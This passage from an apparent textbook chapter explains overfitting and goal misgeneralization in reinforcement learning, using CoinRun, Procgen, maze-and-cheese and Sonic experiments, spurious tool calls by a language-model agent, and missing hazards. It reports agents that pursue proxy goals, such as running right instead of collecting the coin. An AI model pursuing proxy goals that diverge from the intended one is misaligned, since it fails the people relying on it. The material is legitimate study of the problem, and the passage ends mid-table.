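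They then added a second network, trained to predict which of two screens came earlier in an episode, and trained the policy's features to prevent accurate predictions. The test score rose only from 162.3 to 163.7, well within the variation between runs.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured directly how much the features reveal about the level. Their measure is the mutual information $I(Z;L)$ between the features $Z$ and the identity of the training level $L$. It is zero if the features give no clue to the level, and it reaches $\ln n$ if they always identify one of $n$ equally frequent levels. They proved that the expected value on the training levels exceeds the expected value on the full distribution by at most

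$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\, I(Z;L)} ,$$

where $Z$ stands for the policy's features and no value is larger than $D/2$. In a game with values from 0 to 10, $D$ is 20. If the features identify every one of 200 training levels, the bound is about 4.6 points. With 10,000 levels it falls to about 0.9, even if the features still identify every level. A policy that can tell its levels apart therefore has limited room to exploit this once the levels are numerous.

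Their experiments support the central claim made in 2021. Separating the policy and value networks in PPO reduced information about the level by 20% in the policy's features and increased it by 35% in the value network's features, compared with shared features. Separate networks also scored better than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain the improvement.

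Other parts of the earlier account held up less well. Separate networks improved PPO even without advantage prediction, and adding it did not noticeably change scores. Training the policy network to predict values could also help if each update used a large and varied batch of experience. Garcin and colleagues therefore distinguish information in a value estimate that applies to all levels from information specific to particular levels. For example, being near the goal raises the value in every level, so a policy can use that information in a new level, but a link between blue tiles and a long level is useless there. On this account, the level-specific part of value prediction causes the harm, and a varied batch reduces that part.

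### Mazes with a rule and mazes without one

Zhang and colleagues show how much an agent can memorise and how little of this can be told from its training score. Their simplest maze is an empty room of 9 by 9 cells with five objects in random places. The agent gains 1 point each for taking a red diamond and a blue diamond, and loses 1 point each for taking a bomb and a thunder symbol. Taking the key adds 0.1 and ends the episode. The agent also loses 1 point if it has not taken the key after 200 steps, and 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. The best possible return is 2.1, from taking both diamonds and then the key. An untrained agent that moves at random usually runs out of time, so its expected return is negative.

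The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels and tested them on separate levels. For each number of training levels, they ran 20 training jobs and averaged the results of the three agents with the best training scores. Because they didn't use test scores to choose the agents, the selection did not inflate the test results.

The researchers also ran a version in which the training levels had no general rule to learn. In each training level, every object's reward changed sign with probability one half. The level's number determined the changes, so a diamond that gave a reward of −1 in level 17 did so in every episode of that level. They discarded levels in which every reward was negative and rescaled the others so that the best possible return stayed at 2.1. An agent can do well in these levels only by recognising the level and remembering which objects give positive rewards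 there.

They left the test levels unaltered, so diamonds still paid 1 point and bombs still cost 1 point. The table gives the scores of agents with convolutional networks, the standard type for images:

| Training levels | Usual rewards, training | Usual rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
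| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With the usual rewards, all four groups of agents had perfect training scores, whether they failed on new levels or played them perfectly.

With random rewards, the agents memorised which objects gave a reward in 1,000 levels almost without error. At 10,000 levels their capacity began to run out, although their training score of 1.2 was still far above that of random play. Their test scores stayed below zero throughout because the training levels contained no information about which objects would give a reward in the test. The test levels came from a different distribution than the training levels, so the difference between the two scores is not purely a generalization gap. The experiment mainly shows that these networks could memorise 1,000 levels when memorising was the only way to score well, so a high training score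 with the usual rewards does not prove that an agent has learned a general skill.

Zhang and colleagues also tried milder randomness, in which each reward changed sign with a probability of 0.2. With 1,000 levels, the convolutional agents scored 2.0 in training and 1.1 in the test. With 10,000, they scored 1.6 and 1.5. They could no longer memorise all the flipped rewards, and relied more on the rule that diamonds usually give a positive reward. The test levels had no flipped rewards, so the rule was more useful there than in training.

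An agent can memorise one part of a task and generalise in another. One agent trained on 1,000 more complicated mazes with random rewards. It knew which objects gave rewards in each training maze, which it could only have memorised. But when the researchers started it from an unfamiliar place in a training maze, it found its way to those objects without difficulty, unlike the agent trained on ten mazes. Getting around walls works the same way in every maze, and 1,000 mazes were apparently enough for the agent to learn it.

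The type of network also mattered. A fully connected network has separate weights for every cell of the maze, so what it learns about a diamond in one corner does not automatically apply in another, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere. With the usual rewards, fully connected agents also scored 2.1 in training at every number of levels, but only −0.6, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.9 in the test.

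To test whether the convolutional networks generalized better because they were worse at memorising, the researchers tried larger ones. These memorised better than the fully connected networks, scoring 1.6 against 1.3 in training with 10,000 random-reward levels. With 100 ordinary levels, they still had the better test score, 1.4 against 0.9. Evidently, a network can have more capacity for memorising but use less of it when its structure suits the rule of the game.

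### CoinRun, from 100 levels to an unlimited supply

Cobbe and colleagues measured the same effect in a more complicated setting, CoinRun, the platform game in which the agent runs right to reach a coin. The agent must get past gaps, saws and moving enemies, and a fall or a collision ends the episode. It is rewarded only for reaching the coin. Because the coin is always at the right-hand end, researchers could not tell from these levels whether an agent was heading for the coin or simply running right, so they later tested this by moving the coin. The seed determines the number of sections, their length and height, and the obstacles. Levels range from very easy to hard.

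The researchers trained agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others on an unlimited supply. All played for 256 million steps. The whole experiment ran five times with newly drawn training sets, and each final score is an average over 10,000 episodes. The researchers compared a three-layer convolutional network, known from earlier Atari agents, with the 15-layer IMPALA network. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for a selection of the training sets:

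| Training levels | Three layers, training | Three layers, held out | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels and about two thirds of new ones. The score on new levels may overstate what they had learned, because Kanagawa and Kaneko found that a player choosing at random between running right and jumping right completes about 62% of CoinRun levels.

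The better architecture improved the score by ten points with 500 levels but made no difference with 100. A plausible reason is that any network can find too many shortcuts in 100 levels, whereas 500 levels rule out enough of them for a suitable structure to help. With 16,000 levels, the three-layer network still overfitted noticeably. It scored 1.7 points lower on held-out levels than on training levels, and its held-out score was 2.5 points below that of agents trained on unlimited levels. For the IMPALA network, the gap at 16,000 levels was only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

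How many levels an agent needs depends on the game. In RandomMazes, another game from the same paper, the agent must find a goal in a maze of up to 25 by 25 cells but sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. It has to remember where it has been, so the researchers added a memory component to the IMPALA network. The gap between training and fresh levels was 11.7 percentage points with 16,000 training levels and 5.6 with 32,000, and it disappeared only at about 128,000. The researchers were unsure how well this type of memory suits such tasks, so part of the gap may be due to the network rather than the mazes.

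In supervised learning, the training score usually falls as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. The three-layer network in CoinRun largely followed this pattern. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with coins scattered over many platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The held-out score rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the late rise in the training score to the mixture of easy and hard levels, since an agent with a large set can learn skills on easy levels that help it with harder ones. At the low point, there may have been too many levels for the agent to memorise but too few for it to learn a general skill.

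### The sixteen games of Procgen

CoinRun became the first of Procgen's sixteen games, and agents memorised levels in the other fifteen too. In StarPilot, the agent shoots at enemies while dodging their fire; in BigFish, it plays a fish that must eat smaller fish and avoid larger ones; and in Heist, it plays a thief who collects coloured keys to open locks. The generator varies the graphics and backgrounds as well as the layouts, so that an agent cannot rely on a fixed appearance.

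Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets overfitted strongly, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the training score rose again once the set was large enough, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms.

Repeating the whole series for every new method would take a lot of computation, so the researchers recommended fixed training sets. Agents train on 500 levels at the hard setting, or on 200 levels at the easy setting for only 25 million steps. The researchers chose 500 because agents begin to generalize at around that number, which leaves room for better methods to improve the result. A gap measured this way therefore reflects how well a method generalizes from a deliberately small set of levels, and the same method might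 have no gap with 100,000 levels.

### Penalties, distortions and noise

If more levels are not available, a researcher can try to make memorising harder. Cobbe and colleagues tested several such methods, called *regularisation*, on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels with the IMPALA network, where the remaining gap was about 19 points.

A weight penalty, or L2 regularisation, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss that training minimises. A connection that helps in only one of 500 levels has a small average benefit, which may not outweigh the penalty, so training favours connections that help in every level. In CoinRun, the best penalty factor was $10^{-4}$, which noticeably reduced the gap between training and test scores. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training, so that no single feature is always available. It helped less than the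 weight penalty, worked best at a probability of 0.1, and needed twice as many training steps.

Data augmentation distorts the screens the agent trains on. The researchers covered rectangular patches of each screen with random colours. In some episodes this hides a wall or background that identifies the level, so the policy can't rely on it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch, also significantly improved the score on held-out levels. Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the weight penalty was only slightly better than the best of them alone. The researchers took this as a sign that all three may address similar causes.

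Randomness in the agent's moves helped most. Replacing some moves with random ones improved generalisation more than any of the regularisation methods, and so did increasing the reward that PPO gives for keeping several moves probable. An agent that strays from its usual route sees more of each level, which makes a memorised route less useful. But in Zhang and colleagues' small mazes, random starting points and randomly repeated moves during training raised test scores only a little, and the agents still fitted random rewards almost perfectly.

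Not all of the CoinRun results held in Rogue-Gym. With ten training dungeons, the weight penalty again gave the best score on unseen dungeons, but batch normalisation made the agent worse, and a larger network helped only slightly. By the end of training, most of the agents scored lower than a random player in unseen dungeons, and even the best scored far lower there than in its training dungeons. Ten dungeons may contain too little information about dungeons in general. When Kanagawa and Kaneko tried three of the methods again with 20 and then 40 training dungeons, scores on unseen dungeons improved for all three, though only slightly for one.

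### Larger networks and better architectures

In CoinRun and Procgen, larger networks had a smaller gap between training and held-out scores, even though they can memorise more. With 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues improved on the IMPALA network by using five residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) instead of three and doubling the number of channels (the separate feature maps in each layer). Beyond that size they saw diminishing returns. In Procgen, they doubled and quadrupled the IMPALA network's channels, which multiplied the number of weights by about four and sixteen. The larger networks learned significantly faster and scored significantly higher on held-out levels, while the three-layer network hardly learned to play at all.

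Later work has improved on these 2018 to 2020 scores for agents trained on few levels, partly by changing how the network passes on the features it finds in the image. The IMPALA network produces a grid of features, one set for each region of the screen. It then "flattens" the grid into one long list, and the next layer has a separate weight for every feature in every position. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, averaged each feature over all positions instead. With this small change, the network outperformed larger and more complex ones on Procgen, especially on held-out levels.

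The gain was greatest in games where the view does not follow the agent, so the same object can appear anywhere on the screen. The researchers suggest that the averaged network is less sensitive to such shifts. This advantage resembles that of convolutional networks over fully connected ones in the 2018 mazes, because flattening again gives the next layer separate weights for each position.

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, then rendered the sixteen Procgen games at resolutions from 48 by 48 to 112 by 112 pixels without changing the field of view. In a network that flattens the grid, the next layer grows with the number of pixels. With four times the basic number of channels, that layer has about 2.1 million weights at the standard 64 by 64 pixels and 6.4 million at 112 by 112. If the network averages the grid instead, the layer has about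 33,000 weights at any resolution.

The agents trained on 200 levels at the easy setting. The scores use a scale where 1 is about the best possible score and 0 is about what an agent can achieve without seeing the screen. Most versions reached roughly 0.9 on the training levels. On held-out levels, the best flattened network scored 0.527 and the best averaging network scored 0.674, which is 28% higher. The flattened network did best at 80 by 80 pixels and got worse at higher resolutions, while the averaging network kept improving up to 112 by 112. Training at 112 by 112 took about 2.7 times as long as training at the standard resolution.

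Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the growing layer after the grid holds the flattened network back. In support, narrowing that layer also improved the results, as did adding a block of layers that shrinks the grid before flattening. But not all of the improvement comes from less memorising. The largest gains were in games with small or distant objects, such as StarPilot, Dodgeball, Maze and Heist, where a blurred screen hides things any player needs to see. Sharper screens also helped somewhat when the agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels and so had no fixed set to memorise.

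Even the best network of 2026 has a considerable gap between training and held-out scores under the standard protocol. For the averaging network with the most channels, the gap narrowed from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest, almost entirely because the held-out score rose. A better architecture can generalise better from the same 200 levels, but many shortcuts still work in all of them.

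### When a small gap means little learning

Agents with nearly the same gap between training and held-out scores can differ in how well they play. In CoinRun, the three-layer network trained on 16,000 levels solved 87.6% of held-out levels, with a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The IMPALA network trained on 4,000 levels solved 95.9%, with a gap of 1.8 points.

The difference can be larger in a harder game. After two billion training steps in CoinRun-Platforms, agents with 25,600 training levels scored 12.2 on both training and held-out levels. Agents with unlimited levels also had almost no gap, but scored about 16. Cobbe and colleagues found that training with unlimited levels settled only after about six billion steps, at a score of 20. The agents that scored 12.2 on both sets of levels had therefore memorised little, but they still had much of the game to learn.

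An untrained network acts more or less at random, so the gap between its scores on training levels and unseen levels is about zero. As it learns, its training score may rise first through skills that work on any level and later through memorising. In Rogue-Gym with ten training dungeons, scores on unseen dungeons rose early in training and then fell for most agents, while training scores kept improving. Stopping early would have given a smaller gap and a better score on unseen dungeons, although the gap would have been smallest before any training.

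Methods meant to improve generalization can also narrow the gap between training and unseen-level scores just by lowering the training score. If a weight penalty lowers the training score from 9 to 7 and leaves the score on unseen levels at 6, the gap shrinks from 3 to 1, but the agent plays new levels no better than before. One Rogue-Gym agent trained part of its network to compress each screen into a few independent factors. It had the second-best score on unseen dungeons, but also a much lower training score than the other trained agents. Both differences narrowed its gap, but only the higher score on unseen dungeons was an improvement.

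## Training levels that do not reveal the right behaviour

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour without memorising any level. This happens when two different rules score equally well on every training level, so the reward does not favour the one its designer intended.

Suppose a generator always puts the cheese in the top right corner of the maze. One policy heads for the cheese. Another heads for the top right corner and stays there, with or without cheese. The table shows their returns in mazes from this generator and in mazes from a changed generator that can put the cheese anywhere:

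| Maze | Place of the cheese | Return of "go to the cheese" | Return of "go to the corner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze 1 | Corner | 10 | 10 |
| Training maze 2 | Corner | 10 | 10 |
| Held-out maze, same generator | Corner | 10 | 10 |
| Changed maze | On the way to the corner | 10 | 10 |
| Changed maze | In a side passage | 10 | 0 |

Both policies have perfect in-sample and out-of-sample scores and a gap of zero. Only the last maze separates them. In general, two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are tied on the training levels if

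$$R(\pi_1,\ell_i) = R(\pi_2,\ell_i)\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n,$$

even though their returns differ on other levels that the designer cares about. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the condition in terms of goals. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal (reach the corner) is also optimal for the true goal (reach the cheese). It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal falls short on the true one.

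Training can produce the corner policy even when that policy scores slightly below the best one. If 1% of the training mazes have the cheese in a side passage, the corner policy averages 9.9 instead of 10. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.1 points of the best, it may stop at the corner policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that, when returns lie between 0 and 1 and the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than the shortfall from the best return that training leaves, some policy that pursues the wrong goal on every level counts as a successful result of training.

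When two behaviours score equally well in training, which one the agent learns depends on the learning method, including the network's structure, its initial weights and the order in which it learns things. Researchers call a method's built-in tendency to favour some behaviours over others its *inductive bias*.

### Scoreboards and clouds in Sonic

Training levels can fail to reveal the right behaviour when something irrelevant on the screen changes as the agent progresses. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward for moving right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Maps of which pixels most influenced the agent's decisions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, as well as clouds and background textures. The clouds slide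 backwards as Sonic runs forwards, and the scoreboard changes as the level goes on, so the agent can use either to judge how far it has got.

To test how much an agent could learn from the scoreboard, Song and colleagues trained one that saw nothing else. It reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the IMPALA network, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The improvement is probably real, but test rewards remained low, so the scoreboard cannot have been the only cause of the poor performance on fresh levels.

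In *observational overfitting*, an agent overfits to how a level looks, even if the underlying game works the same way in every level. "Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning" isolates this effect in an artificial control problem where the agent receives two groups of numbers. The first group has 100 numbers and encodes the state in the same way in every level. The second has 1,000 numbers and also encodes the state, but scrambles it differently in each level.

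With a single training level, a policy can read the state from the first group of inputs, the second group or any mixture of the two and earn the same return. In a new level, whatever it reads from the second group is wrong. For the simplest case, with one step per episode, Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random initial weights cannot remove the reliance on the second group, so a gap between performance in training and on new levels must appear. In longer episodes, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of misleading inputs. Adding layers to the network reduced the gap. The extra layers did not let the network represent any new policy, but they changed the inductive bias, and therefore which of the policies with equal training returns the network learned.

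More training levels make cues of this kind less reliable, as with the coloured tiles in the mazes. Testing on held-out levels also exposes the fault, as it did with the 11 Sonic levels.

### The moved coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the coin and running right lead to the same place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on such levels, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

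Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin only slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same test, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent might have done better simply because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. A 59% success rate could easily be mistaken for partial understanding of the task, even though most of those coins were just in the agent's way.

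Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. An agent that gets stuck or walks into walls has a *capability* failure instead. To tell the two apart, they calculated the probability that an agent's path through a small grid came from trying to reach some square rather than from following an arbitrary rule for moving. The probability was 0.9999 for an agent that went straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

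A large training set can change the kind of failure without preventing it. An agent trained on only a few levels memorises moves that do not work elsewhere. Training on many levels gives it robust skills, but it can still use them to pursue the wrong goal.

The policy and the value function had learned different wrong goals. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value function had learned that being beside the wall at the end of the level is good. The value estimate was highest near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. In a version of the game where the agent could pass through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far.

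### Why held-out levels from the same generator miss the cue

A test on fresh levels from the original generator would have given the CoinRun agents a good score. If two policies earn the same return in every level that the generator can produce, they also have the same expected return:

$$R(\pi_1,\ell)=R(\pi_2,\ell)\ \text{ whenever } p(\ell)>0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\pi_1)=J(\pi_2).$$

Testing on a million held-out levels would give a very precise estimate of this common value but show no difference. The agent has not overfitted in the strict sense, since $\hat{J}_{\text{in}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$ can be zero. The whole loss is $J(\pi)-J'(\pi)$, which is due to the change of distribution. Running right is a good way to collect coins if they are always on the right in the levels the agent will play.

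Adding a few levels of a different kind can help, even though adding more of the same kind does not. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often, and more such levels improved the result further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and then spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level. Agents trained this way also collected coins elsewhere. The training levels had to include enough cases where running to the end was not enough to get the coin, but they did not have to cover every place a coin might be.

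Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. The agent still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training and gradually enlarged the region. The agent improved, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

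A designer who does not suspect a cue will not know which levels to add. Reading the policy can sometimes help. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can follow. In training, the goal and a patch of lava were always in the same places. The tree showed that the agent had learned only enough for this layout and had not learned to look for the goal. The agent did get stuck when the goal or lava moved. A person cannot read an ordinary network with millions of weights this directly.

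An agent can also learn to follow an irrelevant cue if doing so earns the same reward as the right behaviour. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code is useful. They rewarded the agent only for a correct final answer. Every factual question carried an irrelevant tag, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. When the researchers put this label on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label.

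Accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. The agent could run a pointless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so testing only the final answers would have missed most of the effect. But with another tag, an instruction on how to format the answer, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

When the mathematics problems carried tags that suggested programming, the agent made few needless Python calls on factual questions. It had made little progress on mathematics during training, and Yang and colleagues conclude that a false link forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. They removed the false link between labels and searches by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5 points. Needless searches on the labelled problems fell to 0.2%. The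 penalty distinguished the right behaviour from the false link without any new kind of question, because it gave the agent information that the final answers did not contain.

### Colour, shape and the random seed

When several policies score equally well in training, the scores do not determine which one an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line in random places, so either colour or shape was enough to identify the goal. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests a preference for colour over shape.

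Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that shrinking the screen to 64 by 64 pixels hid the line about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth. They redrew both objects to remove this difference and trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line while others chose the gem.

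Their explanation is that the agent receives separate red, green and blue images, and a yellow object appears in both the red and the green one, so an agent can learn to find the goal in either. An agent that relies on the red image barely detects a green line and goes to the gem, while one that relies on the green image can find the line. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

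Some agents behaved in ways that no other agent did. For example, of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. One training run is therefore weak evidence of which behaviour a method will produce when several fit the training levels equally well, because a second run with the same settings may produce a different one.

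Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found more regularity across many agents. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a new maze every episode. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object $A$ over $B$ as

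$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} .$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agents preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. So the agents chose fairly consistently, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour had mattered more with the yellow line. There may be no general rule for which feature matters more, because the particular colours, shapes and backgrounds all affect how easily a network can detect each one. Agents also remained attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second. If both goals were red, for example, the agent developed a weaker preference for the new shape than it would have otherwise, apparently because redness was already enough to find the goal. Reversing the order of the two goals could change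 the final preferences considerably.

These effects complicate the popular conjecture that training tends to find the simplest goal that succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about CoinRun, suggests that "go to the end" should need fewer of the network's weights than "pick up the coin and go to the end", which leaves more weights free to vary and makes the simple goal easier to find. The idea is plausible, but the post offers no experiment. A comment on it suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more, and the persistence of early goals in Brown and Young's agents is consistent with this.

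### A hazard missing from the training levels

The generator could only produce levels with the coin on the right. In other cases, the generator can produce levels on which the policies would score differently, but the training set happens to contain none of them. Suppose 1% of mazes have a trap that ends the episode. If no maze in the training set has a trap, a mouse that walks around traps and one that walks straight into them get the same training score.

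If a fraction $p$ of levels contains the hazard, the probability that $n$ independently drawn levels all lack it is $(1-p)^n$. For 100 levels and a hazard in 1% of them, this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The table gives the probability for other cases:

| Training levels | Hazard in 1% of levels | Hazard in 0.1% of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
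| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

The training set needs about $3/p$ levels for a 95% chance of including at least one example, which is 300 levels for the 1% hazard and 3,000 for the 0.1% hazard. Playing more episodes in the same levels makes no difference. A test set can miss the hazard too. With 100 training levels and 100 held-out levels, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 contains a 1% hazard, in which case the careless mouse looks perfect on both sets.

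One example of a trap may not teach the agent a general rule. If 1% of mazes contain the trap, a set of 500 levels has five of them on average, and an agent can memorise a safe route through each. Learning more than that also adds little reward. A mouse that loses all 10 points in 1% of mazes loses only 0.1 points on average, so it scores almost as well as a careful mouse. If falling into the trap is much worse than failing to find the cheese, the average return understates the difference between the two mice.

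Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, therefore counted disasters separately from other failures. Their simplest test was a 5 by 5 grid with one goal cell, which gave 1 point, and one lava cell, which took 1 point away. An episode ended when the agent reached either cell or after 50 steps. In the harder version, the agent saw only the 3 by 3 cells around it and uncovered the map as it moved. The researchers trained agents with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network, until the agents had mastered the training grids, then tested them on new grids from the same source.

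The agents often walked into lava in unseen grids, even after training on 1,000 grids. Every training grid contained lava, so the agents had encountered it many times, but they had not seen enough different arrangements of lava, goal and walls. A training set with no lava would be a more severe case, because it would give an agent even less basis for learning to avoid lava.

Two additions reduced the number of disasters, even with very few training grids. The first was to train nine networks from different initial weights and average their estimates of each move's value. If one network mistakenly gives a high value to a step into the lava, the other eight usually outweigh it. The second was a *blocker*, a separate network trained on the agent's past moves to predict which ones end in lava. If the blocker's predicted probability of disaster for the chosen move was above a threshold, the agent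 took its next-best move instead. With more than 100 training grids, agents using only the blocker solved fewer new grids than plain DQN, possibly because the blocker also stopped safe moves.

Kenton and colleagues also tested averaging and voting in a simplified CoinRun with lava as the only obstacle. They trained five PPO agents on each of four sets of levels, which ranged in size from 10 to 200 levels. Unlike in the grid, combining the five agents had no significant effect on how often they failed, which here meant falling into the lava. In the grid, disaster follows one step after the mistake, but in CoinRun the agent lands several steps after it jumps and cannot change course in the air. In a blog post, OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suggests as a further reason that the sequence of moves may not make sense as a whole if a different network prevails at each step.

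With 10 training levels, disagreement among the five value estimates still helped to predict a fall one step ahead, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask a person for help. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and for agents with more training levels.

### Places the agent never goes

Even if the training levels contain everything the agent needs to learn from, the agent may never encounter some of it. Unlike a supervised learning program, which sees every photograph in its training set, a reinforcement learning agent sees only the parts of a level that it visits. Once it has found a good route, it has little reason to try others.

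*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrated this on an empty 5-by-5 grid. In training, the agent always started in one corner, and the goal was four steps away along the same edge. Reaching the goal earned 2 points, and every other step deducted 0.04, so the direct route earned $2-3\times0.04=1.88$. In the test, the agent started in a different corner, eight steps from the goal. The agents used Q-learning with a plain table of values instead of a neural network, so misleading features could not cause a failure.

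One type of agent usually took the move with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The other added a bonus for moves it had rarely tried, choosing the action $a$ in state $s$ with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}} ,$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried that move there, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Both types quickly became optimal in training. Over 100 runs, the agents with the bonus also reliably found the best route from the new corner, while results for the others were worse and varied widely. Once the first type had found the short route, it seldom visited the far side of the grid, and its values there remained poor. Its training score did not suffer.

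Witty and colleagues distinguish three sets of states. *On-policy* states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy. *Off-policy* states are others it could reach from its usual start by acting differently. *Unreachable* states are valid positions that it could not reach from that start by any sequence of moves. In Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid, the researchers filled in one line segment before the game began. The agent could never have met this exact state in training. The change brought it closer to finishing the level and would not have troubled a player who understood the game, but the agent's total reward fell to about a tenth of its usual value.

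An agent's routine can also create misleading cues. If a mouse always reaches the second fork after twelve steps, "turn left at step twelve" works as well as recognising the fork. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this *policy confounding*. The step count correlates with the fork only because the mouse always takes the same route, and the correlation disappears when something pushes the mouse off it. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a change in the environment. The agent can fail just by taking a different path, even if the rewards, the screen and the rules of movement stay the same.

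The remedy depends on which problem the agent has. More exploration of the training mazes cannot teach the mouse about traps if none of the mazes has one, but it may be enough if the traps lie off the mouse's usual route. A researcher can test for the second problem by starting the trained agent in unusual places in its training levels. Witty and colleagues suggest having the agent take several random moves first, or letting a person or another agent play the opening and then hand over control. If the agent then fails in a level it otherwise solves, its experience of that level is probably too narrow.

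*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* found that random exploration throughout training can improve generalization but also make the agent's value estimates less accurate. *Explore-Go* (2024) instead confines the extra exploration to the beginning of each episode, so the agent starts its normal play from a wider range of positions. This should help most with *reachable* tasks, such as a new starting square in a known maze. A maze with new walls contains states that the agent could not have reached in training, however much it explored. Practice on additional states can still help there indirectly, as training on distorted images helps a classifier, but performance can be arbitrarily bad.

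### Choosing levels by regret

More levels, more exploration and different levels thus solve different problems:

| Source of the tie | More levels from the same generator | More exploration of the same levels | Levels of a different kind |
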